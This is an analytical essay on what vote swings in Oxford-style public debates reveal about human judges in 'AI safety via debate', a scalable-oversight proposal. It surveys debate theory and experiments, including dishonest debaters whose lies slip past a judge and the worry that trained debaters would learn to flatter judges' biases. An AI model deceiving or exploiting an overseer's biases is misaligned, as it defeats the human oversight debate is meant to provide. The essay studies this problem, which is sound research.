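# What vote swings in public debates show about human judges of AI debates

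## How public debates and AI debates are judged

In an Oxford-style public debate, two sides argue for and against a statement, called the motion, and the audience votes on it before and after hearing them. The side that gains more votes between the first vote and the second wins. AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which answer is correct. Both kinds of debate depend on how non-experts respond to argument, so years of voting records from public debates might be evidence about the human judges of AI debates.

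On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a series based in Toronto, staged a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued For. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued Against. In the first poll, 67% of the audience sided with For and 33% with Against. In the second, 64% sided with For and 36% with Against, according to the official tally that a reader quoted beneath Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organiser's results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a three-point win for Against, although most voters still agreed with the motion. The hall's voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people voted by email, and von Wendt could not establish how many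 did.

### The Oxford-style format

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the format used by the American series Intelligence Squared. Each side has two or three experts on the topic, and a moderator keeps order. Each speaker gives a seven-minute opening statement. The speakers then spend about half an hour answering questions from the moderator and the audience and responding to attacks from the other team. Finally, each speaker has two minutes to close. Other series use different timings. The Munk debate on AI, for example, had six-minute openings, short rebuttals and some 40 minutes of open discussion.

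The live audience at an Intelligence Squared debate votes For, Against or Undecided before and after the debate. Each side's vote swing is its share of the second vote minus its share of the first, and the side with the larger swing wins. In the debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", For gained 20 percentage points and Against gained 5. Both sides can gain in the same debate because undecided voters pick a side.

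The result under this rule does not depend on which side most of the room agrees with. In a 2016 Munk Debate on whether Donald Trump could make America great again, the For vote rose from 14% to 20% and the Against vote fell from 83% to 80%. Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate* lists For as the winner. A 2018 debate on populism ended with 28% For and 72% Against, but the organisers declared a draw because opinion in the hall had not moved, as Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* explains. One debater who won under this rule called it deeply flawed in a piece at Econlib, partly because a side that starts with no supporters has none to lose.

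### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while at OpenAI. Their starting point was a limit on how people train AI systems. A person can demonstrate a task for a system to imitate, or can rate the system's attempts. Neither works when the task is so hard that the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as helping a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model. In the simplest version of debate:

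1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The judge's instruction might be to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

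In this protocol the debaters choose their own answers, and they may choose the same one. In experiments, researchers usually give one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one instead, so that they can count how often the judge picks correctly. Debate is mainly a training method. Once training is over, a user can take the system's opening answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure at any of these points and been wrong, so the debate stops only when a debater has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.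 The debate also follows a single line of argument and leaves out other topics, such as beaches and prices. If both debaters are strong, the line they took is evidence about the ones they did not take, much as an amateur can judge from one game between two Go professionals which player is probably better.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, they hope training will settle at a point where each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. If it is false for some kind of question, training will reward whichever lies the judge fails to catch. They say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

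Irving and colleagues' theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge cannot count them all, but can require the debater to say how many lie between 1 and 50 and how many between 51 and 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so any two counts that add up to 26 must include a false one. The opponent points to a false count, the debater splits that range in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount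 of memory, however long it runs. A judge who checks one system's answer without an opponent to point out flaws can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the 2018 framework's assumption of perfect play required the honest debater to carry out exponentially long computations, which no real system could finish. The paper presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even when the dishonest one uses exponentially more. This makes the theory's demands on the honest debater more realistic, but the proofs still treat the judge as a procedure that has no opinions and doesn't tire.

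The 2018 paper's one full experiment also used a program, an image classifier, as the judge. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge saw only six of its pixels. When the six pixels were picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, it won 74.4% of the time, because the dishonest debater could switch to a different false digit during the game.

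Debate made the judge right more often but left it with a systematic error that recurs in the same direction. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, whereas the successful lies in debates clustered on a few digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably responsible, since debaters could reveal only inked pixels and the honest one had no way to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

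Researchers usually test whether the argument between debaters helps a judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. The judge still hears from a system that knows more, but has to find the flaws in its case alone. If the consultant's answer is chosen at random from two, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time. If judges are more accurate in debate than in consultancy, that suggests the opponent helped.

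### Whether people are good enough judges

None of the proofs show that a human can do the judge's job. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which focuses on the judge, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that debate acts as an amplifier. It could help judges who drop their biases once someone points them out to reach better answers than they would alone. But it could leave judges worse off if they welcome statements that flatter their biases, because a debater trained to win would learn to supply them. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above it.

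"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed experiments to test how well people judge debates. AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so people would play the debaters as well as the judge. Such an experiment needs questions with known answers, false answers that sound plausible, and debaters who know more than the judge. It also has to suppress "tells", such as a tone of voice or a hesitation that gives a human liar away, since an AI might have none. The paper's open questions include how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified or trained, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether groups do better than individuals. The hope was to find "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters, amateurs who had beaten many professionals at predicting world events.

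Their own trials were informal. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who picked the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, not knowing this, never corrected the mistake. In a later debate on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask questions throughout, and every judge, including several who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater. Two debates prove very little, but the first shows that an honest debater can lose for reasons unrelated to anyone's skill at lying. Larger studies followed, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* cites one from 2022 in which debate did not help human judges and one from 2023 in which it did.

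Irving and Askell also feared that human debaters would lie badly, which would make honesty look stronger than it is. AI systems can now debate in their place. In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies in an Intelligence Squared debate, with 15 minutes' notice of the motion (MPR News, 2019). The audience judged its human opponent, Harish Natarajan, the winner (Carville and Kahn, 2019, *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*). In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 written-up Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of them. It outscored the humans mostly on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and matched them on most measures of substance.

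*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster, since human experts could tie, after coaching, with an AI limited to human speed and message length. These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would do when an equally able system argues back. It does mean that experiments with human debaters may understate the pressure a judge of AI debates would face.

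### Four differences between the two settings

Many public motions depend on values and have no agreed correct answer. Whether a government should subsidise preschool depends partly on what preschool does for children and partly on what one thinks taxes are for. The motion about AI and existential threat is closer to a factual claim, but no one in the hall could check it. A vote swing on such a motion cannot show whether the audience moved towards the truth. Experiments on AI debate avoid this problem by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. In real use, though, AI debate would be applied to questions with no other source of truth, and public motions resemble those more closely than the experimental questions do.

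Speakers in public debates also usually believe their own side. Bengio and LeCun, for example, each argued his own view of the dangers of AI. But in a typical AI debate experiment, one debater defends an answer that the researchers know is wrong. A public audience mostly chooses between two sincere cases, so we learn little from its votes about whether people can catch a speaker who knowingly argues for a falsehood.

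A vote swing measures how much an audience's opinion changed, whereas a verdict in an AI debate records which answer the judge chose. Someone who starts with the right answer and keeps it adds nothing to a swing, but counts as a success when judging an AI debate. If the 2016 Munk debate had been decided by majority vote, Against would have won by 80 to 20. The two measures are still related. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters to name a winner and to give their own position before and after reading, and positions tended to shift towards the side the rater had named. This pattern is equally consistent with raters being persuaded by the better case and with raters giving the win to whichever side had moved them.

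Finally, a public debate is spoken in front of a crowd, while most judges of AI debates read a text alone. People in a hall hear the speakers' voices and one another's laughter and applause, but a reader has only the words. Zhang and colleagues could count the laughter and applause from the Intelligence Squared transcripts. Irving and Askell favoured finished transcripts because they remove eye contact and tone of voice from the judge's evidence. A reader can also go back and compare a debater's early statements with later ones, which is hard to do during a live debate.

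## What a vote swing measures

Audiences at Oxford-style debates change their votes a good deal. *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) found that the vote moved an average of 10.3 percentage points towards the winning side across the 119 debates that Intelligence Squared US had held since 2006. Drutman counted only decided voters, so this figure differs from the official vote swing. If a room goes from 40% For, 40% Against and 20% Undecided to 50% For, 40% Against and 10% Undecided, For gains 10 points officially, but its share of decided voters rises only from 50% to about 56%.

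The average also uses the winning side's swing in each debate, whichever side won. Swings toward For and swings toward Against therefore can't cancel out across debates, and the average would be above zero even if audiences changed their votes at random. Arguing for the motion seems to bring no advantage over arguing against it. Zhang and colleagues counted 52 wins by the For side, 53 by the Against side and three ties in 108 debates from the series, and *Winning on the Merits* (2017) counted 60 wins by the For side in 118.

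Drutman and a colleague sorted the debates into five subjects. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics, the lowest of the five. Drutman suggests that audiences have the most to learn about scientific questions, because they know least about them, and have fewer party positions to rely on. But some of the largest swings came on motions closer to slogans than to technical questions. "Men are finished" moved the vote by 46 points, "Ration end-of-life care" by 38 and "Ban college football" by 37.

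All of these are net figures. Drutman notes that in some debates a fair number of people changed their minds in opposite directions and offset one another. In a panel of American voters described in Good Authority's *How much shifting*, about 11% changed whom they intended to vote for, but many of these changes also cancelled out, and some were probably randomness in how people answer surveys. A swing also leaves out any change of mind too small to change a vote. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that people who voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable.

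### Why the less popular side tends to gain

Take a room with no undecided voters, in which a share p supports the motion. Suppose the two sides are equally persuasive, in the sense that each converts the same share c of the other's voters. For keeps p(1 − c) of its own voters and wins c(1 − p) from Against, so its new share is

p(1 − c) + c(1 − p) = p + c(1 − 2p).

When p is more than a half, the last term is negative and For loses votes. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.2, 14 of every 100 voters leave For and 6 join it, so its share falls from 70% to 62%. Against gains 8 points and wins the debate because it had more people to convert, although it was no better than For at changing people's minds. A second evenly matched debate in front of the same audience would bring For down to about 57%, and a third to about 54%.

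The formula does not depend on whether the motion is true. Suppose it is true and 70% of the room believes it at the start. If each side converts a fifth of the other's voters, only 62% of the room will be right at the end. If 30% had believed it at the start, the same rates of conversion would have raised that share to 38%. To keep its 70%, the true side would have to convert 47% of the other side's voters to make up for losing a fifth of its own. A swing towards or away from the truth is therefore weak evidence of whether truth helps or hurts a debater, unless one also knows how the room was divided at the start and how many people crossed in each direction. Judges of AI debates also have prior beliefs, so the same caution applies to shifts in their opinions.

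### Transition tables

The figures that would settle the matter form a transition table, which shows what share of the voters who began in each camp ended in each camp. O'Connell, in *Winning a Debate*, explains its use with an example from whuber, a contributor to the question-and-answer site StackExchange. An audience starts at 20% For, 60% Against and 20% Undecided, and ends at 30%, 40% and 30%. By the official rule For has won easily, with a gain of 10 points against a loss of 20. But here is one way in which 1,000 voters could have produced that result:

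| First vote | Ended For | Ended Against | Ended Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (200) | 62 (31%) | 72 (36%) | 66 (33%) |
| Against (600) | 174 (29%) | 256 (43%) | 170 (28%) |
| Undecided (200) | 64 (32%) | 72 (36%) | 64 (32%) |
| **Total (1,000)** | **300** | **400** | **300** |

Against converted 36% of For's 200 voters, while For converted 29% of Against's 600. Against also won slightly more of the undecided voters, 36% to For's 32%. For still comes out ahead in the totals because 29% of 600 is many more people than 36% of 200.

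Other patterns of vote changes fit the two polls equally well. For example, 100 Against voters could have switched to For and another 100 could have become undecided, while nobody else moved. In that case, For was clearly the more persuasive side. We cannot tell these two evenings apart from the before and after percentages alone.

Intelligence Squared began recording individual changes of vote in 2012, which let O'Connell check how often the problem arises. O'Connell compared the official results of 88 debates with the results under a stricter rule, where a side wins only if it converts a larger share of both opposing and undecided voters than the other side does. The two rules produced opposite winners in six debates.

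| Motion, in brief | First vote: For / Against / Undecided (%) | Change: For / Against (points) | Winner by swing | Winner by conversion rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger warning: safe spaces are dangerous | 57 / 25 / 18 | −1 / +10 | Against | For |
| Preserve net neutrality | 60 / 23 / 17 | 0 / +8 | Against | For |
| Legalize assisted suicide | 63 / 11 / 26 | +4 / +11 | Against | For |
| Break up the big banks | 35 / 19 / 46 | +13 / +20 | Against | For |
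| Pentagon budget cuts would help America's enemies | 20 / 58 / 22 | +9 / +8 | For | Against |
| Republicans must move to the center to survive | 63 / 14 / 23 | +2 / +14 | Against | For |

In all six, the official winner was the side with fewer supporters at the start, as we would expect from the formula. In the debate on safe spaces, 44% of Against voters switched to For, while only 26% of For voters switched to Against. Of the undecided voters, 39% moved to For and 33% to Against. About 15% of the whole audience switched from For to Against and 11% switched the other way, so roughly a quarter of the audience changed sides, even though For lost only one point in the official count.

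Six reversals in 88 is not many, and O'Connell concludes that the official rule is reasonable for the purposes of the show. The stricter rule also has its own bias. A side that starts with at least half the vote nearly always wins under it, because a few converts make up a large share of a small camp. If a room is split 70 For and 30 Against, and ten people on each side press the wrong button in the second vote, the totals don't change. But the transition table will show that For lost 14% of its voters and Against lost 33%, so For wins by conversion rates even though nobody was persuaded.

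The official rule treats a debate as even when both sides convert equal numbers of people. The vote then stays the same, but the more popular side has converted a larger share of its opponents. O'Connell's alternative treats a debate as even when both sides convert equal shares of their opponents, which moves the vote towards 50–50. Both standards are reasonable, but neither directly measures the quality of the arguments.

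### What the records show about initial popularity

The economist Robin Hanson noticed the pattern after debating Bryan Caplan, another economist, whose position began as a strong favourite and ended as a weaker one. Hanson then compiled the results of the 27 debates Intelligence Squared had held by then. *Why Refuse To Debate* reports that the side with less initial support almost always gained, often by a lot. Hanson therefore advised any side that is currently ahead to avoid debating.

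A gain of this kind doesn't always mean a win, since both sides can gain in the same debate. To deal with this, Tabarrok (2009), in *Debating Economics*, looked only at decided voters in the data Hanson had collected. Positions that started with less than half of the decided vote still tended to grow, and those with more than half still tended to shrink.

O'Connell's later debates give weaker support. O'Connell saw no obvious bias in who won at most starting positions (between 20% and 50%). But For lost six of the seven debates in which it began with at least 60% of the vote. In three of those losses, which are in the table of reversals, For had converted voters at the higher rate. A fair coin gives six or more heads in seven tosses about 6% of the time, so these seven debates are not strong evidence on their own. O'Connell also compared For's gains in the 11 debates where it began with 55%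 or more with its gains in all the others, and found a difference that chance would produce less than once in 200 tries. But O'Connell chose the 55% line after looking at the data, and warns that those debates may have differed in other ways. Debates that began with Against far ahead showed no similar pattern, which does not fit the formula well, because the formula treats the two sides alike.

Drutman found the tendency across the 119 debates, most strongly on science and technology. It largely disappeared on politics and economics, where a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one. Northwestern Law describes one such case, a debate on whether the electoral college had outlived its usefulness. Support for the motion rose from 63% to 70%, and the motion won. *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* (Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech, 1998) also found that minority and majority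 debaters came out ahead equally often in Danish television debates.

The formula can account for some of this. A popular side's expected loss is c(2p − 1), which shrinks when few people change sides. If each side converts only 2% of the other's voters, a side that starts at 70% loses less than one point, and any difference in the speakers' skill would hide it. Drutman's finding that opinion moves least on politics fits that account, although the analysis doesn't include the conversion rates needed to test it. The American samples also overlap. Hanson and Tabarrok used the same debates as each other, and Drutman's 119 debates start at the beginning of the series, so they include those debates and many of O'Connell's. The studies are best read as several analyses of one series with a self-selected audience.

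Tabarrok rejected the equal-shares explanation, arguing that if debate pulled opinion towards an even split, the world would be full of even splits, whereas people usually reach a consensus on matters such as whether voodoo works. That argument seems hasty, because organisers choose motions on which informed people still disagree, and they give each side equal time, which believers in voodoo rarely get. Hanson guessed that equal time itself causes the shift towards an even split, since a position that fills half of a long, high-profile event starts to look about as plausible as its rival. Sympathy for the underdog is a less likely cause, because the organisers do not reveal the first vote until the debate is over, according to *Winning on the Merits*.

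Tabarrok also argued that evenly matched debates should on average leave the vote unchanged, because new information should not push a rational person's view in a predictable direction. This is true of a person's confidence in a claim, but a vote records only whether that confidence is above or below 50%. As an extreme case, suppose 70 For voters each think the motion is 55% likely to be true, 30 Against voters think it is 20% likely, and the debate is equally likely to raise or lower everyone's figure by ten percentage points. Average confidence is not expected to change. But For gains no votes if the figures rise and loses all 70 if they fall. A popular side whose supporters are only slightly convinced can therefore expect to lose votes even if everyone reasons perfectly.

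### Undecided, insincere and missing votes

The argument so far assumes that people answered honestly in the first vote. Tabarrok suspected that many who claimed to be undecided were lying, and preferred this to the equal-shares explanation. The number of undecided voters fell sharply in every debate Tabarrok looked at. In one, 30% of the audience claimed to be undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Tabarrok found it hard to believe that so many people had heard nothing in the previous ten years to convince them either way, and that most of them then made up their minds on the same evening.

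*Debating Economics* does not explain why this would help the less popular side. It would if people with unpopular views were more likely to hide them in the first vote. But people may also answer "undecided" out of politeness, to show they are willing to listen, or because they are unsure what the motion means. Whatever their reasons, these voters matter a great deal to the result. In the Danish debates, the speakers' average gain in votes was roughly proportional to the number of people undecided at the start.

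Caplan's worst defeat shows how an audience's understanding of a motion can affect the count. In a 2013 Intelligence Squared debate on immigration, Caplan's side lost 4 percentage points and the other side gained 28. Most of that gain, 24 points, must have come on balance from undecided voters. In *Debate Results*, Caplan argues that a New York audience thinks of itself as pro-immigration, so many people first voted For or Undecided on that basis and realised how radical the motion was only during the debate. In a follow-up at Econlib, Caplan added that even a teammate had at first endorsed the motion metaphorically. As a test, Caplan proposed that the moderator tell the audience, before both votes, to vote For only if they wanted to end all restrictions on the migration of workers. Caplan offered to bet that the radical side would then gain more votes than its opponents.

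Caplan has made similar complaints about the vote after winning, when he had no loser's motive to find fault with it. *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, written after he won another immigration debate, repeats Tabarrok's doubts about the undecided and suggests that the arguments that gain the most votes are ones that sound good immediately and that the audience has not often heard. He reasons that a familiar argument has had its effect before the first vote, and that the audience will not follow one that takes a long time to establish. Caplan offers this as a suspicion and has no data for it, but the part about familiar arguments is hard to dispute, because even a strong argument will produce no swing if everyone in the hall already knows it.

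People can also cheat. A supporter of For can vote Against at the start and For at the end, which takes one vote from Against and adds one to For. In a room of 200, five people doing this would widen the gap between the two swings by five points. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, the director of the Soho Forum debate series says he believes that most people vote sincerely and that cheats on opposite sides tend to cancel out, but he regards any margin under 5% as a tie. Of the forum's first 60 debates, 14 had margins that small. Before one of them, the side opposing the motion published a post suggesting that supporters game the vote. That side won by 2.43 points, and the forum marked the result "open to question". Close results are common elsewhere too. In 30% of the debates that Zhang and colleagues studied, the two sides' swings differed by less than ten points.

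Some people vote only before or only after the debate. If the organisers count their votes, a swing can appear because the two groups of voters are different, even if nobody has changed their mind. The Soho Forum's voting app discards these votes automatically, and Epstein says it does so fairly often. This prevents the false swing but also excludes people who left early, who may have reacted to the debate differently from those who stayed.

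### The Munk debate on AI risk

In the 2023 Munk debate on AI and existential threat, the For vote fell from 67% to 64%. Munk Debates (2023), summarising a press report, stated that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This statement treats the net swing as the number of people who changed their minds. The For vote would also have fallen by three points if 13% of the audience had gone from For to Against and 10% had gone the other way. At the start, 92% said they were willing to change their minds, but the published totals do not show how many did.

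Two equally persuasive teams could have produced the whole result. For started with 67% of the vote and Against with 33%. If each team converted about 9% of the other's voters, For would lose about six points and gain about three, giving Against the three-point swing that made it the official winner.

An even simpler explanation is that the second vote was taken by email, and the two sides may have replied at different rates. If 70% of the For voters and 80% of the Against voters had answered, the count would have come out at 64 to 36 without anyone changing their mind. The result first shown was also different, at 61 to 39, which is twice the final swing. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt reports counting hands among the people visible behind the stage and getting nearly a tie. The vote therefore gives no reason to think that either LeCun and Mitchell or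 Bengio and Tegmark were more persuasive.

### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

The swing was much larger when IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies in 2019. Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed that preschools should be subsidised, 13% disagreed and 8% were undecided, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). Afterwards 62% agreed and 30% disagreed, so each side's share moved by 17 points, in Natarajan's favour.

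IBM's team later pointed out that the debate started unevenly, with only 21% of the audience left for the machine to convince and 87% for Natarajan (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021, *An autonomous debating system*). The team had an interest in explaining the defeat, but the arithmetic supports its point. Suppose that each debater converted the same share c of the other's original supporters and that the undecided had no net effect. Project Debater would then lose c × (79 − 13) points, or 66c. At a conversion rate of 10%, equal persuasion would produce a loss of 6.6 points, a little over a third of the actual 17. The loss would be 13.2 points at 20% and the full 17 at about 26%.

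How much of the defeat was due to Natarajan's skill depends on the conversion rate, which can't be worked out from the before and after totals. A rate of 26% in both directions would be high but is possible, since both camps lost at least that share in the debate on safe spaces. If the true rate was nearer 10%, Natarajan was clearly the more persuasive speaker. The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) concluded that Natarajan had persuaded more people to change their minds. That is very probably right about the number of people, but it doesn't follow that an undecided or opposed listener was more likely to be moved by Natarajan than by the machine.

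At least the count appears to have followed the same people. Government Technology's *Human Bests IBM's Project Debater AI in Public Showdown* reports that 416 of about 700 spectators voted both before and after, so the net movement of 17 points corresponds to some 70 people. The audience also voted on which debater had better enriched their knowledge of the topic. According to Felix, 58% chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan. Many of those who chose Project Debater must have agreed with it from the start, and the official result, which was based on changes in votes, could not count them in its favor.

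## What winning sides do in recorded debates

Even when a vote swing is too large for the starting split to explain, the totals do not show what the winning side did to earn it. Several groups of researchers have used recordings and transcripts to study which ways of speaking, arguments and audience reactions were correlated with winning. None of them told the debaters how to behave, so they could not establish what caused a side to win. A habit can be correlated with winning because it persuades people, because skilled debaters tend to have it, or because it comes more easily to someone who is already ahead.

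### Delivery and argument on Danish television

The most detailed observations come from 37 hour-long debates that the Danish Broadcasting Corporation televised between 1975 and 1985, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 18. In each debate, two debaters argued for views they really held. Each questioned three witnesses of their own, one at a time, and the opponent then cross-examined them. About 100 "jurors" in the studio voted yes, no or undecided. They were a random sample of the citizens of Silkeborg, a town whose party support matched the country's, so they resembled the electorate more closely than the self-selected audiences of New York debates do.

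Kock and colleagues studied the 31 debates that survive on tape. They looked for roughly 50 features, from tone of voice to type of evidence. For each feature, they considered only the debates that were not tied and in which just one debater had the feature, and counted how often that debater gained more votes.

| Feature of the debater | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intense gaze at the audience or witnesses | 11 | 0 |
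| Energetic posture | 11 | 1 |
| Firm, directive gestures | 13 | 2 |
| Modulated voice | 9 | 3 |
| Monotonous voice | 1 | 10 |
| Had the last word when questioning witnesses | 19 | 2 |
| Limited the claim explicitly | 12 | 3 |
| Closing speech with a single ground | 11 | 3 |
| Closing speech with multiple grounds | 2 | 12 |
| More ideological grounds than the opponent | 0 | 10 |
| More laughter than the opponent | 6 | 14 |

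A debater had the last word by ending a round of questions on a point that helped their case, either with the witness's final answer or with their own remark. Debaters with a single ground built the closing speech around one main reason and used their other material to support it. An ideological ground appeals to a broad value that covers the issue. In a debate on abortion, one side appealed to the principle that nobody may exterminate others, and the other to a woman's right to control her own life. Kock and colleagues suggest that such appeals fail because they tell the audience nothing new about abortion. The opponent of abortion in the same debate also made a limited claim, saying the question was not whether abortions should happen at all, but whether any reason should be enough, however trivial.

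Kock and colleagues conclude that the jurors voted for evidence and thoughtful reasoning. Some of the other records fit that conclusion. Hostile debaters won four times and lost four, and debaters who accused their opponent of a hidden agenda won twice and lost seven times. But debaters with clearly more statistics than their opponents won only four times and lost seven, so the jurors did not reward every kind of evidence. Debaters can also use the winning habits of pressing a single point, limiting the claim and finishing strongly, whether or not the point is true.

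For 20 of the debates, Kock and colleagues also had figures on how many jurors moved between the camps. Different styles seemed to win different voters. Debaters who did best among the undecided tended to be lively and to use ideological arguments and polarised wording. Those who did best among the opponent's supporters were more moderate and earnest, and gave specific examples of one main point. On average, about ten jurors were undecided at the start and eight of them took a side, while nine of the 90 with an opinion switched sides. A switch counts double because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the moderate style usually worked better. In 1989 two media experts named five politicians as exceptionally good on television. Four of them had appeared in the series, and all four had lost. The lively style might do better at Intelligence Squared, where more voters are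 often undecided.

Of roughly 50 features, two or three would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck alone. The record for a single ground, 11 wins and 3 losses, could also be luck, since a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. The records for intense gaze and for having the last word are too extreme for luck to be a good explanation, even among 50 features.

A more serious problem is that the researchers coded the features themselves, already knowing who had won. They acknowledged this but argued that they had little temptation to bias the coding because they had no hypotheses to prove. But someone who knows that a debater won may see more intensity in that debater's gaze without having any theory about gazes. Medical trials have a similar problem, because the people who assess patients sometimes know who received which treatment. *The impact of blinding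 on trial results*, a meta-analysis, found that this knowledge probably leads trials to overestimate benefits. According to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, earlier reviews had estimated the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

The results on first-hand examples depended partly on the researchers' judgment. In 22 cases, a debater devoted a whole testimony to a witness's own experience. These debaters did better than average, but not significantly. The researchers then removed five whose examples they considered irrelevant or trivial, and the rest had won nine times and lost twice. Weak examples may well persuade nobody, but people are also more likely to judge an example weak if they know that it failed.

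The jurors first voted after both debaters had briefly presented their views, so the swing could not include any votes that a debater's manner won in those first minutes. The records cover persuasion during the questioning and the closing speeches, and may miss much of the effect of a first impression.

### Appearance and the problem of counting turns

*Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes* (Paxton and Dale, 2014) combined the transcripts of 48 Intelligence Squared debates with ratings of the debaters' attractiveness. More than 90 undergraduates in California gave the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, based on a small portrait of each debater. A program counted personal pronouns, negative emotion words, and hedges such as "maybe" in the transcripts. Paxton and Dale expected attractive debaters to do better, partly because a study of Finnish elections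 had linked good looks to extra votes.

Paxton and Dale found that more attractive debaters were more likely to be on the winning team when they argued For, but less likely when they argued Against. Negative words from either side were associated with Against victories, and hedging made no clear difference. The organisers could have worded any motion the other way round, which would have swapped the labels without changing anybody's views. Paxton and Dale therefore suggest that the labels themselves affect voters, who may sense a conflict between the negative label "against" and an attractive person.

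A simpler explanation may be that the debates themselves differed. Attractive debaters on either side were associated with a For victory, which would happen if For won the debates that had better-looking panels on both sides. Similarly, a motion on a grim subject such as assisted suicide leads both sides to use more negative words, and Against may have won more of those debates. Comparing the two teams within each debate would remove such differences, but Paxton and Dale's models did not include that comparison.

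With only 48 debates, coincidences of this kind are likely. The models can make such a coincidence look like a nearly certain pattern because they treat each speaking turn as a separate observation. There were more than 6,000 turns, or about 125 per debate, but all the turns in a debate share one result, and a debater's attractiveness rating is the same in every turn. This is like tossing 48 coins, writing down each result 125 times, and calculating as if there had been 6,000 tosses. The margin of error on the share of heads is about 14 percentage points either way with 48 tosses, but only about 1.3 points with 6,000. Treating turns as separate observations also gives more weight to debaters who took many short turns than to those who took a few long ones.

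Paxton and Dale made this choice because each debate had only one outcome and very few speakers took part in more than one debate. For the same reason, the number of turns is a poor measure of how much evidence there is, and the reported probabilities for attractiveness, below one in a thousand, are much too low.

The results for attractiveness are also hard to reconcile. Paxton and Dale used one model to predict the winner and another to predict how much more the vote moved towards For than towards Against. In both, a higher value meant a better result for For, yet the coefficient for attractiveness by side was +0.12 in the model of winners and −0.06 in the model of vote changes. Paxton and Dale describe the two sets of results as very similar, although they mention a slight shift towards Against. Because the signs differ and there were few debates, the study gives little reason to believe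 that good looks help one side and hurt the other.

*M2P2* (2020) also divides debates into small pieces, and describes a system that predicts from a one-minute clip whether the speaker's team won. Its Intelligence Squared data consist of 852 clips from only 58 debates.

Brilman and Scherer, in *A Multimodal Predictive Model of Successful Debaters*, used a better test of prediction. They trained a program on 29 Intelligence Squared debates, used it to predict the winner of a thirtieth, and repeated this for each of the 30 debates. The program used measurements of voice, face and word choice from the opening and closing speeches. It was right in 22 debates, wrong in one and undecided in seven. The reported accuracy of 85% counts each undecided case as half right. Brilman and Scherer had also dropped the six closest debates in their collection, which makes the task easier, and had left out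 the question round, the longest part of the evening.

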